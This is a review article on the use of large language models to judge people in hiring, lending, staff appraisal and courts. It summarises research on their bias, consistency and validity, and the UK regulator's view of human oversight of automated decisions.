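# Large language models as advisers on evaluative decisions about people: bias, consistency and oversight

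## Asking a language model to judge a person

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a file about a person and return an opinion, or verdict, on that person. Employers use them to sort job applications, and they can also advise a lender on a borrower, a teacher on an essay or a manager on a member of staff. These decisions are evaluative because they depend on a judgement of how good, fit, deserving or trustworthy someone is, and not on facts alone.

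Suppose a company wants to hire a backend software engineer, someone who builds the parts of a website that visitors never see. The advertisement asks for backend experience and three skills: building the interfaces through which programs exchange data, querying databases, and automated testing. An applicant's CV shows three years of backend work and all three skills. The company's software sends the advertisement and the CV to a language model, which returns a score out of 100, a recommendation to shortlist or reject the applicant, and a paragraph of reasons.

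*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested a case of this kind on several models. MiniMax-M3 gave the engineer's CV an average score of 72.0 over 20 attempts. When the researchers deleted the evidence for three required qualifications, the average fell to 59.5. When they instead added three optional extras to the original CV, it rose to 81.2. Yet when they asked the same model to shortlist or reject the candidate, it shortlisted every version every time. An employer with a pass mark of 65 would therefore have rejected the weakened CV, even though the model shortlisted it. Another model, GPT-5.6, wrote the CVs, so they were tidier than most that recruiters see.

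A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to estimate which fragment of text is likely to come next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The user supplies a text called the prompt, which here contains an instruction, the advertisement and the CV. To build each fragment of its reply, the model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, and the surrounding software picks one. If the software picks partly at random, the same prompt can produce a score of 72 one time and 68 the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the software always picks the most likely fragment, which removes much of the variation but not always all of it. Roy and colleagues used a temperature of zero and still queried the model 20 times per CV to allow for differences between replies.

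The wording of the prompt also affects how much room the model has to express doubt or give reasons. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told their models to act as a hiring manager and answer with exactly one word, yes or no, which leaves no room for either. A request for a score leaves some. In both cases, the model generates the verdict the same way it generates any other text, without a separate measurement of the applicant.

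### Three kinds of question

A single application raises different kinds of questions, which is easy to miss because the model's answers all come in the same confident format.

Some judgements about a person can be checked later, such as whether a recruit will still be in the job after a year or will sell more than the average recruit. An employer can record the verdict, wait, and compare it with the outcome. This measures the verdict's validity, meaning how closely it tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. In practice, the employer can make this comparison only for the people it hired, because it doesn't learn how those it rejected would have performed. The recorded outcome is also often a manager's opinion that someone performed well, which is a judgement of the same kind as the one being tested.

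Other questions apply a written rule, such as whether the file shows the required licence or whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, found employers using yes-or-no "kill questions" of this type at the start of the hiring process. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the result of such a filter does not count as a decision for data protection purposes, because the system enforces a fixed rule without weighing anything about the candidate. A rule is harder to apply when the evidence is in the free text of a CV and a model has to recognise it. Roy and colleagues asked their four models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. Where the researchers had removed the evidence for required qualifications, so that the question had a right answer, the models' rates of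 detecting the removal ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Some questions about a person have no agreed answer, such as whether they have good character, would fit in, or deserve a second chance. Suppose an applicant once reported a former employer to a regulator. One reader of the file sees integrity, and another sees someone who will cause trouble. They may agree on every fact and still disagree, because they rank honesty and loyalty differently. Waiting does not settle the disagreement, because if the applicant reports the next employer too, each reader will take it as proof of what they already thought. A model asked the same question will still return a score, and that score will reflect some ranking of honesty against loyalty, whether or not anyone at the company chose it.

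Real selection processes mix the three. The ICO describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. Everyone who meets the basic requirements, such as the right to work, takes an assessment of personality traits the company considers desirable. The right to work is a matter of rule. The company could check later whether people with those traits do the job better. Sensible managers differ on whether it should want people of that temperament in the first place, and a validity study would not settle that disagreement.

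### Advice and automated decision

A verdict on an applicant is advice if it goes to a person who weighs it and may overrule it, and an automated decision if it takes effect on its own. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) gives an example of automation. The employer's system scores an application, and one that scores below a set threshold may fail before any recruiter reads it.

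The UK regulator, the ICO, doubts that these tools only give advice, though most employers who use them would say so. Under UK law, a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that a person must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In one of its case studies, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but she reads only the green candidates closely, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although she clicked the button, the ICO classes the red candidates' rejections as solely automated because the tool had in effect already decided them, while it treats the decisions about the green candidates as human.

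Large numbers of applications push managers towards relying on the tool's scores without reading the applications themselves. If 10,000 people apply for 100 posts, 99 in every 100 must be rejected, and the time saving that justified the tool comes mostly from not reading their applications. A wrongly low score is then the error least likely to be discovered, because nobody opens the applicant's file. The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews all the scores and answers, looks at other material such as CVs, and then decides on each candidate.

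The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on more than 30 employers who spoke to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes that many are likely to be relying on solely automated decisions rather than treating the output as advice. The employers volunteered, and the exercise was not an audit or investigation, so it cannot show how common this is across the economy. It does suggest that employers' descriptions of their own hiring processes are poor evidence of how those processes work.

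Interviews with recruiters give similar evidence. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 recruiting professionals in the United States in late 2025, nearly all of whom felt that they alone controlled their decisions. One lets an AI agent screen CVs and moves the 15% it approves to interview "almost blindly", but still feels in control because she is the one responsible. Another sees no need to double-check the people her tool filters out. AI also influenced decisions less visibly, because recruiters had it write the job description, the interview questions and the scoring guide, and summarise the interview for the hiring manager. A manager who decides from such a summary makes a real choice, but from material that software has selected, and one recruiter remarked that hardly anyone goes back to the transcript. The researchers looked for people who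 already used generative AI, so the interviews show how the influence works but not how many recruiters are subject to it.

### How widespread the practice is

There are now good figures on AI in business, but far fewer on AI that judges people, and almost none of those are specific to language models.

The broadest official count of AI use by American firms comes from the US Census Bureau. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Other surveys report much higher figures. A Federal Reserve comparison (2026) sets the 18% beside an employment-weighted 78% from an Atlanta Fed survey. Weighting explains part of the gap, but the Census Bureau's own weighted figure is less than half of 78%, so the surveys must also differ in whom they reach or what they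 count as use.

SHRM, the American professional body for human resources, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. Some 39% worked in organisations that had adopted AI in HR, and recruiting was the most common area, at 27%. Adoption was 60% among the largest organisations and 33% among small ones. The most common recruiting uses that SHRM lists are writing job advertisements, screening and matching CVs, and scheduling interviews. Only screening and matching involves judging candidates, so the 27% is closer to an upper limit on official use of AI for that purpose. Any unofficial use would be additional, and the Census researchers found workers using AI in firms that had not formally adopted it.

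The ICO found that British employers used automated tools to score written applications, score interview transcripts, and predict personality from a candidate's language and tone on video. Employers used them mainly for posts that attract many applicants and for early-career posts, where CVs contain little information.

Figures on the use of software in staff appraisal are high but cover much more than AI. An employer survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that 90% of US firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, but many such tools are ordinary software. For the European Union, the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) draws on a representative survey from 2024 and 2025. It defines algorithmic evaluation as the automatic rewarding and benchmarking of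 workers, together with the assignment of tasks by customer rating. Such evaluation is most common among clerical workers, and in finance, retail, hospitality and information technology. About 9% of EU workers are subject to both algorithmic evaluation and digital monitoring of their activity, a combination typical of office work.

The clearest figure outside employment comes from schools. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* reports that about one in three teachers surveyed in 2024 had used AI at work, with around 75% in Singapore and fewer than 20% in France and Japan. A quarter of those who had used AI did so to assess or mark students' work, which is roughly one in twelve of all teachers. That share has probably grown since.

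The evidence on lending is only indirect. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, 33.9% of US finance and insurance firms were using AI on 3 May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all firms. These figures cover AI use for any purpose, including marketing. None of these surveys measures how often banks ask a model whether to trust a borrower, clinics or care agencies ask one whose need is greater, or courts ask one about a defendant. Researchers have tested how models behave on made-up lending and medical triage files, but those tests don't show who uses the models.

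### The human baseline

A model that judges people badly may still do no worse than the people it replaces or advises, so its judgments should be compared with theirs. For hiring, the usual comparison comes from two field experiments on human employers.

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs, varying whether the name sounded White or Black. White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. Gao and colleagues summarise the gap as about 3.2 percentage points, over a callback rate of 6.5% for Black-sounding names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) ran a much larger version of the experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. They compared similar jobs within the same employer and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names.

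Because the researchers wrote the applications themselves, real differences in qualification cannot explain either result. The experiments covered different employers and different places, so the two numbers do not show that discrimination halved over 18 years. Both experiments measured only callbacks, not who would have got the job or who would have done it well.

Human judges are also inconsistent in ways unrelated to race. When Roy and colleagues built their CVs, they asked 15 specialists from the relevant professions to check that each pair had a stronger and a weaker member. The average agreement score was 81%, even though the cases were designed to be easy, with one CV in each pair having a qualification that the other lacked. The figure is only a rough indication because there were so few specialists, but it still means that "what an expert would say" is a less firm standard for a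 model than it sounds. There is little reason to expect closer agreement on questions of character, where experts do not share criteria.

### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

The field experiments test for unequal treatment of like cases, in which two people who are alike in everything relevant to the decision receive different verdicts. Outcomes are unequal between groups when one group receives favourable verdicts at a higher rate than another. The selection gap is the difference between these rates in percentage points. People often call both unequal treatment and unequal outcomes bias, but a system can have a lot of one and none of the other.

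Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a post, and a system shortlists everyone with five years of unbroken employment. Sixty men and 40 women qualify. The system ignores names and sex, and it treats applicants with the same work record alike. But the women's selection rate is still 20 percentage points lower than the men's, which makes a woman two-thirds as likely as a man to be shortlisted.

Suppose a different system assesses 100 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. It shortlists only the man in ten pairs, only the woman in another ten, and both or neither in the remaining 80. Men and women are shortlisted at the same rate, but in 20 pairs the system gives different answers to applicants who differ only in name.

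Something like the second pattern appears in real models. Roy and colleagues put Indian surnames on their CVs, some of them associated with castes and tribes that the Indian constitution protects, and found no statistically significant link between the type of surname and the score. Individual scores could still differ widely, which can harm an applicant even if the differences cancel out on average. On the same weakened IT CV, the model GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar", a name from the protected category, 55 points and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. On a senior legal CV, another model scored the name from the protected category 23 points higher. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, and chance variation between runs may account for some of the difference.

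Both tests also require someone to decide first which differences between applicants matter. If an employer considers a two-year break from work irrelevant, then two applicants who differ only in that respect are alike, and a lower score for one of them is unequal treatment. If the employer takes the break as a sign of unreliability, the same lower score is what the standard is meant to produce. An employer who leaves this choice to a model will get scores that treat the break one way or the other, without having decided which it wanted.

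## What standard the model applies when people disagree about the standard

When a company asks a model whether the backend engineer is a "strong candidate", it leaves the model to weigh three years of experience against, say, a year out of work or the lack of one of the three skills. The weights come from the text the model learned from and the developer's later training. They aren't written down, but researchers can estimate them by changing one detail of a file at a time and recording how the score changes.

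A written scoring guide, or rubric, lets the company make part of that choice itself. Suppose the rubric allots 40 points to backend experience and 20 to each of the three skills, and instructs the model to ignore breaks from work. Someone at the company has then decided that experience is worth two skills, and an applicant who disagrees has a specific decision to object to. The model still has to judge whether a student project counts as experience, and how many of the 40 points two years should earn. It can also misapply a clear rule, as MiniMax-M3 often did with its checklist of qualifications. And if the rubric has a line for "integrity" or "team fit", the model is again choosing the standard for that line.

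### Leanings on disputed workplace questions

Models from different developers lean the same way on employment gaps. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on two opposite statements, one saying that a candidate with an employment gap performs as well on the job as one without, and the other saying that such a candidate does not. The models had to answer on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The researchers scored the answers from +2 to −2, reversed the sign for the second statement and took the average, so that any tendency to agree with both statements would cancel out. They repeated each question 30 times in each of 12 languages.

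All ten models favoured the candidate with the gap, with scores from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2. Seven agreed that such candidates perform as well as others and disagreed that they perform worse. The other three also disagreed that they perform worse, but were neutral or slightly negative on the claim of equal performance. The direction was the same in every language. Guey and colleagues know of no published study establishing whether people with gaps perform as well once hired, so the models favour one answer to a question that the evidence has not settled. Because the ten models came from the United States, China and Europe, an employer who held the opposite view would be unlikely to find a model that supported it by switching supplier.

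The ten models also leaned towards remote work, the four-day week and AI-assisted hiring. By the paper's own scoring rule, nine of the ten disagreed on average with both the claim that men manage better and the claim that women do, but they disagreed more firmly with the claim for men. GPT-5.2 scored the full −2 on the claim for men and about −1 on the claim for women. Guey and colleagues report that all ten models favoured female managers, but for these nine the scores show weaker disagreement with the claim for women, not agreement with it. The results on older and younger workers are much the same.

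Guey and colleagues call a model's leaning a "bias" only where an outside standard exists, such as equality law on sex and age. They call a leaning on employment gaps a preference. They tested the models' opinions about general statements and did not ask them to score CVs. A model could agree that gaps don't matter and still mark down a CV that has one, so an employer who cares about this would have to test the model on CVs.

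### Judging whom to trust

Psychologists commonly divide trustworthiness into competence, benevolence (whether the person means well) and integrity (whether they keep to principles the other party accepts). Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, used these qualities to test what affects a model's answer when the question names no criteria. They described a person as high or low on each quality and stated the person's sex, age and religion. They then asked the model questions such as how much to lend a friend who is starting a business, how much to donate to someone's new charity, or how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter. Two further scenarios concerned a trip guide and a senior manager. Finally, the model rated the person on the three qualities.

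Five models from OpenAI and Google responded to each of 144 descriptions 12 times in every scenario. For comparison, 1,000 people recruited online answered the same questions, 200 per scenario. Both groups distinguished high from low levels of each quality, but the models' ratings differed more between the two levels. In ratings of the senior manager, the average gap between high and low competence was 3.58 points for the models and 1.57 for people.

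The gap between the models and people was widest in the scenarios involving money. In the loan scenario, the correlation between the competence rating and the size of the loan was 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.18 for people. In the donation scenario, the three qualities and the demographic details together explained almost none of the variation in how much people would give. People also let one good impression influence their other ratings. Their ratings of the manager's benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.72, compared with 0.13 to 0.57 for the models.

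Lerman and Dover conclude that the models apply a more rigid version of human trust. They acknowledge that part of the contrast between models and people comes from the study's design. They ran the same model repeatedly, but each human answer came from a different person with their own finances and temperament. Any one of those people might have been quite consistent if asked 1,728 times. In the manager scenario, where everyone filled in a standard trust questionnaire, people's answers tracked the three qualities about as closely as the models' did.

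The weights the models gave each trait also changed with the question. The models gave a more benevolent trip guide more days of the customer's time. But with competence and integrity held constant, most gave a more benevolent borrower a smaller loan, though the prompt didn't include an instruction to do so. A bank might defend this by arguing that soft-hearted people make poor business owners, or it might find it absurd.

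Age, sex and religion mattered mainly in the two money scenarios. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a male borrower than to a female one with the same description. They recommended roughly $2,000 to $14,000 more for Jewish borrowers than for Christian ones, depending on the model, and up to $1,700 more for a 60-year-old charity founder than for a 20-year-old. The human answers showed weaker and less consistent differences, though a sample of 200 people per scenario could reveal only large ones. The dollar amounts don't transfer to bank lending, because the request came from someone thinking of lending to a friend and stated the friend's religion. A bank's loan file would contain more information and would seldom mention religion.

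### Rating staff on an undefined scale

Staff appraisal often uses a five-point scale that runs from "unsatisfactory" through "meets expectations" to "outstanding" without defining those expectations. Human managers seldom give the two lowest ratings on such scales, and they place most people in the middle or just above it. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested whether a model does the same in three studies with GPT-5-mini, each using a firmer measure of performance than the one before.

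The researchers first asked the model to rate the 2024 performance of each chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, giving it only the names of the executive and the company. About 60% received the middle rating and almost none the lowest. The researchers then replaced the rating labels with fifths of the group, so that a 1 meant the worst 20% of these executives. The model gave a 1 to 0.2% of them and a 2 to 3.4%, although by definition each category should contain 20%.

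Rating three or five executives in one prompt spread the scores out, but mostly upwards. The average rose, and even in groups of five only 0.8% received the lowest rating. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model has picked up the favourable tone in which people usually write about business leaders. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

The applications in the second study differed in quality by design. GPT-5-mini wrote short applications for three junior posts, each at one of five quality levels. One of the weakest, for example, is a single rambling sentence from a graduate who used Excel "a bit". A separate copy of the model rated the applications without knowing the intended level. When it rated them one at a time on the labelled scale, it mostly gave the weakest applications a 2 or a 3. Rating five at a time lowered the average rating this time, and reduced the typical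 gap between the rating and the intended quality from about 0.75 of a point to about 0.5. Rating three at a time helped much less. When the model rated groups of five on the scale based on fifths, it gave each rating to about 20% of the applications, as instructed.

The same model wrote the applications and marked them, so the "correct" answer was its own idea of a bad application. A recruiter might have ranked them differently. The result still suggests that a model can tell which applications are weaker, even when it has trouble deciding how weak an application must be to count as unsatisfactory.

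The third study had a true measure of performance. It used data from an earlier experiment by David Kusterer and Sliwka, in which online workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. Raters saw a worker's result on one page, the average for all workers (42.5% correct) and the spread, then estimated that worker's percentage correct across all ten pages. A good estimate falls between the worker's result on the one page and the general average, because the page may have been unusually hard or easy. For a worker with three of ten correct, the model's estimates were about 36%.

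The model's estimates almost exactly matched the best statistical prediction. Human raters given identical evidence gave widely different ratings, and those who knew that the rating would set the worker's bonus added nearly ten points. Mentioning the bonus did not change the model's estimates. Its average error was about 9 points smaller than the human raters' when no bonus was at stake and almost 13 points smaller when one was.

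When Rilke and Sliwka returned to the labelled scale, the model again favoured the middle rating, giving 56.5% of the workers "meets expectations" even with these figures in the prompt. The clustering disappeared on the scale based on fifths, although the model still rated each worker separately. The model had enough information to rank the workers, but the labels didn't define the cutoffs between ratings. An employer can fix that by stating the cutoffs. All three studies used GPT-5-mini, so the strength of the effect in larger models remains unknown.

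### Whether verdicts track qualifications or performance

Even when the standard is clear, a model may apply it incorrectly. To test this, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of CVs for which the right answer was known. They started from 186 real job advertisements and used two language models to write a CV for each that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. In these pairs, one CV had every qualification the other had and at least one more. Other pairs had equal qualifications and differed only in wording and in signs of race and sex.

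The researchers asked nine models to choose the better of two candidates or decline to choose. *Criterion validity* is the share of unequally qualified pairs in which the model picked the better-qualified candidate. Choosing at random would score 50%. *Discriminant validity* is the share of equally qualified pairs in which the model declined to choose. The table gives results for five of the models. Ranges show how results differed depending on which of two models wrote the CVs, and the last column covers software engineering posts only.

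| Model | Right choice, one qualification apart | Right choice, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

The columns should be read together because Llama 3.3 70B did well on equal pairs partly by declining to choose so often, including when one candidate was plainly better. Llama 3.1 8B made the opposite mistake, picking a winner from most equal pairs. Across the nine models, a median of 93% of the errors on unequal pairs were refusals to choose, which do little harm if a person then reads both files. But many screening systems force a choice. When Castleman and colleagues forced the models to choose between equal pairs, the models tended to select White men least often,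 though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

Larger and newer models did better, and models released since then probably do better still. On real CVs from an online forum, edited in the same way, criterion validity was nine percentage points lower on average. It was also slightly lower when the CVs differed in soft skills such as passion or curiosity (81%) than when they differed in educational credentials (85%). The 81% measures only whether the model noticed a claim such as "passionate about databases", not whether the claim was true.

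The test also leaves out the choices people disagree about. It covers only pairs in which one candidate has everything the other has, and it takes the list of relevant qualifications from the advertisement. If one applicant has a degree and the other has two more years of experience, the test has no right answer. A model could score 100% and still rank such applicants by weights the employer would reject, so Castleman and colleagues describe their measures as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

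*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that even models that were better at picking the stronger candidate could change their verdict when only the presentation of a CV changed.

Other researchers compare the model's judgements with human ones. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, by Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, compares GPT-4's ratings of 736 real CVs with human ratings. The University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that researchers had a model regrade exams in four core subjects, sometimes with little guidance. The model's grades correlated highly with the professors', in some cases almost as highly as a professor's original grades correlate with that professor's later regrading of the same exams. Law teachers may share enough of a standard for a short instruction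 to be sufficient. But agreement with human raters shows only that the model judges as they do, including when they are wrong.

There is little evidence about what happens to candidates afterwards. A Stanford student project by Aditya Sood used 1,594 pairings of CVs and jobs at start-ups to predict who would advance through the interviews. The best method reached an AUC of 0.685, meaning it ranked a candidate who advanced above one who did not about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was hard because recruiters had already screened out the obviously unsuitable candidates. But advancing means that an interviewer liked the candidate, which is another opinion. Of the experiments described here, only the typing task compared a model's verdicts with measured performance, and it gave the model a direct sample of the work, which is better evidence than anything in a CV.

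### Judges, precedent and sympathy

One disagreement about judging is whether judges should respond to anything beyond the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) ran an experiment on GPT-4o that earlier researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The participant decides an appeal in a war crimes case that comes in four versions. The lower court's ruling either follows precedent or departs from it, and the defendant is portrayed as either sympathetic or unsympathetic.

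GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, much like those of law students. Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, and precedent bound them less. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another version, by telling it to consider sympathy. They report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that GPT-4o would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. This should worry anyone who relies on a rubric, because a plain instruction to apply a different standard failed here. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better.

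Posner described further results in an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. In a case about which jurisdiction's law should apply, human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

Posner and Saran think the model's formalism may be a weakness. If experienced judges are better than students, the model's resemblance to students counts against it. This inference is shaky because it assumes that experience taught the judges to respond to sympathy, when that response could equally well be a bad habit. The estimate of the response is also rough, since only 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case. A defendant who makes a poor impression has good reason to prefer a judge who ignores it. The experiment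 can show which standard each decision-maker applied, but not which one was right.

Posner's explanation is that models learn from published opinions, which give the formal reasons for a ruling and leave out much of what influenced the judge. This resembles Rilke and Sliwka's guess about chief executives. If both are right, a model given a vague question will tend to apply the standard that people in the field profess in writing, which may differ from the one they use.

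### Who may set a disputed standard

One reason to apply the same explicit criteria to everyone is to remove the luck of who does the judging. Without such criteria in the typing experiment, a worker's bonus depended partly on which rater the worker got. If the criteria are also in writing, people can dispute them before anyone loses a job over them, and an outsider can check whether the model follows them. Castleman and colleagues could run their test only because the advertisements listed what the employers wanted.

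These arguments mostly support using a rubric and give little support to a model that supplies its own criteria. If the model's own standard is bad, applying it uniformly makes the harm worse. An applicant whom one manager rejects over a career break can apply to another company, but if a model rejects the applicant for that reason, other companies that use it may do the same.

Lazar and Manuali (2024) make a similar point about scale in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, and add that individual people's biases are likely to cancel out over many decisions. That seems too generous to people, because the field experiments with fictitious CVs found that employers on average shared the same racial bias, and lenient appraisers all err in the same direction.

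Lazar and Manuali examined projects that used language models to summarise public consultations, draft statements of consensus, and stand in for voters by predicting their opinions. Their main argument is that models lack the standing to settle conflicts of values, because a procedure for doing so must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, and models cannot at present meet these conditions. People who lose a political conflict need a reason to accept the result, and a majority vote gives them one because anyone can follow the count. Nobody can inspect how a model got from people's views to its answer. Another run might produce a different answer, and someone with an interest in the outcome could try to manipulate the model through the text it reads. A model also cannot be held to account for summarising a consultation badly, as an official can.

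Lazar and Manuali were writing about democratic procedure, and much of their argument rests on political equality and participation. They say that these values matter most when the state's coercive power is involved. Those parts of the argument do not apply to private hiring, because applicants have no right to an equal vote on what a company looks for. Within the law, a company may prefer bold people to careful ones without consulting anybody.

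The loser's complaint applies to hiring too, because a rejected applicant can reasonably ask what standard the company applied and who chose it. If the model applied a standard that nobody chose, the company has given the applicant no reason to accept the result. The worry about manipulation also applies, because an applicant can hide instructions to the model in a CV.

The argument is stronger in courts and public benefits, where the decision-maker acts on the public's behalf. If sympathy for a defendant should count, a legislature or a higher court can establish that and face the criticism. GPT-4o did not count it, but no such authority had ruled it out. Human judges are less answerable than this suggests, because a judge swayed by sympathy can also hide the standard by writing an opinion entirely about precedent. Even then, the losing side can appeal, and critics know whom to criticise.

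A model that applies a standard already written down by an accountable body is no longer settling a conflict of values, so Lazar and Manuali's objection is much weaker there. It applies again wherever the wording doesn't settle the case. One US appeals judge consulted a model about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Supporters of this approach argue that a model can supply evidence of what words ordinarily mean and so leave less to the judge's discretion. Pruss and Allen reject that promise of objectivity in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. The judge still has to choose the model, phrase the question and decide that ordinary meaning should govern the case.

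Posner said at the lecture that for close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." On this view, the human doesn't have to decide any better than the model would. An employer could apply this by having a named manager decide whether career breaks count, write the answer into the rubric, and deal with the complaints.

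## Whether the same person gets the same verdict

A rubric sets the standard, but applicants also depend on the model applying it consistently. The verdict on an unchanged CV can change because the employer reruns the model, asks for another output format, moves the CV within a list, places it next to other text, or switches models.

### Running the model again

Suppose a model accepts a certain CV with probability q on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that it accepts the CV on the first of two runs and rejects it on the second is q(1−q). The reverse order is equally likely, so the two runs disagree with probability 2q(1−q). This is 18% for a CV that the model accepts nine times in ten, and reaches its maximum of 50% for one that it accepts half the time.

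Consistency figures for a whole pool of applicants can hide this. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants get the same verdict on every run and the other ten have a q of 0.5. Two runs will agree on about 95 of the 100 files. A supplier could truthfully advertise 95% consistency even though the verdict for one applicant in ten is effectively a coin toss.

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, tested borderline cases of this kind. (They are not the Gao and Jiang of *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*) GPT-5.5 wrote CVs that met only some of a job's requirements, and the researchers ran 191 of them three times each through GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On each run the model scored the CV from the employer's and the candidate's points of view, and the CV passed if the two scores averaged at least 0.75. Very few passed, which left little room for verdicts to differ between runs. GPT-5.5 gave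 mixed verdicts on two CVs and Opus 4.7 on five. When the researchers applied lower pass marks of 0.59 and 0.575 to the same scores, the mixed verdicts rose to 15 and 14.

At the lower mark, GPT-5.5 gave mixed verdicts on 15 of the 191 CVs. That is only 8%, because most of the 191 failed every time. Of the 58 CVs that GPT-5.5 passed at least once, 15 also failed at least once. For Opus 4.7 it was 14 of 42. Of the 71 cases that had passed all three runs with one model or the other, 11 failed at least once when the researchers ran them three more times.

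In medical triage, models' verdicts on how urgently a patient needs care also vary between runs. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, each of six models judged 50 written cases three times. All three verdicts matched in 78% to 96% of the cases, depending on the model.

Some set-ups hardly vary. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) reports no changed choices in 1,264 baseline checks on small open models. Employers who use a provider's model over the internet have less control. Even at a temperature of zero, rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely fragments of text the model produces, and the provider may update the model without notice. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists both as reasons to repeat the question.

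A model can also be perfectly repeatable but useless for telling candidates apart. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate, and the seven other models recommended every candidate with reservations.

Some randomness can be defended, since a coin toss is a fair way to choose between two equally good applicants for one place. But an employer who wants a lottery can hold one openly and give everyone near the cutoff the same chance. Run-to-run variation may give one borderline applicant a 90% chance and another 40%, and the employer will tell both that the outcome reflects their merits. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but not the differences that come from how the employer asks the question.

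### Asking in a different format

The backend engineer's scores come from an experiment by Roy and colleagues, who gave the same CVs to four open-weight models (models anyone can download) in six question formats. They started with 14 Indian job descriptions in information technology, law, hospital management, medicine and education, each with a CV that had exactly the required qualifications. For each job, they chose three required qualifications and deleted the evidence for one, two or all three, in every combination, to make seven weaker CVs. They added three optional qualifications in the same way to make seven stronger ones. Including the original, there were 15 CVs per job and 210 in all. Each model judged every CV 20 times.

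The formats were a yes-or-no answer, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a comparison of two CVs and a ranking of four. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which a model's average verdict was less favourable when required qualifications were missing. The last column gives the score that best separates the CVs a model shortlisted from those it rejected.

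| Model | Yes/no, one missing | Score, one missing | Yes/no, three missing | Score, three missing | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 13 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 73 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 11 | 2 | 14 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 73 |

When all three requirements were missing, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave lower average scores in all 14 jobs but shortlisted the applicant less often in only two. In the other 12, the yes-or-no format hid the effect. The test favours scores, because it counts any drop in the average, even a fraction of a point that would never change a decision. But an employer who sees the scores can decide how large a drop matters. Optional extras barely changed the yes-or-no verdicts, which is reasonable because the original CVs already qualified.

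When filling in a checklist, all four models reliably spotted what had been added, but they were much worse at noticing when something was missing. MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of omissions, even though a checklist covers separate facts and should be the easiest format to get right. An employer who relied on its checklist to enforce a mandatory qualification would miss most of the applicants who lacked it.

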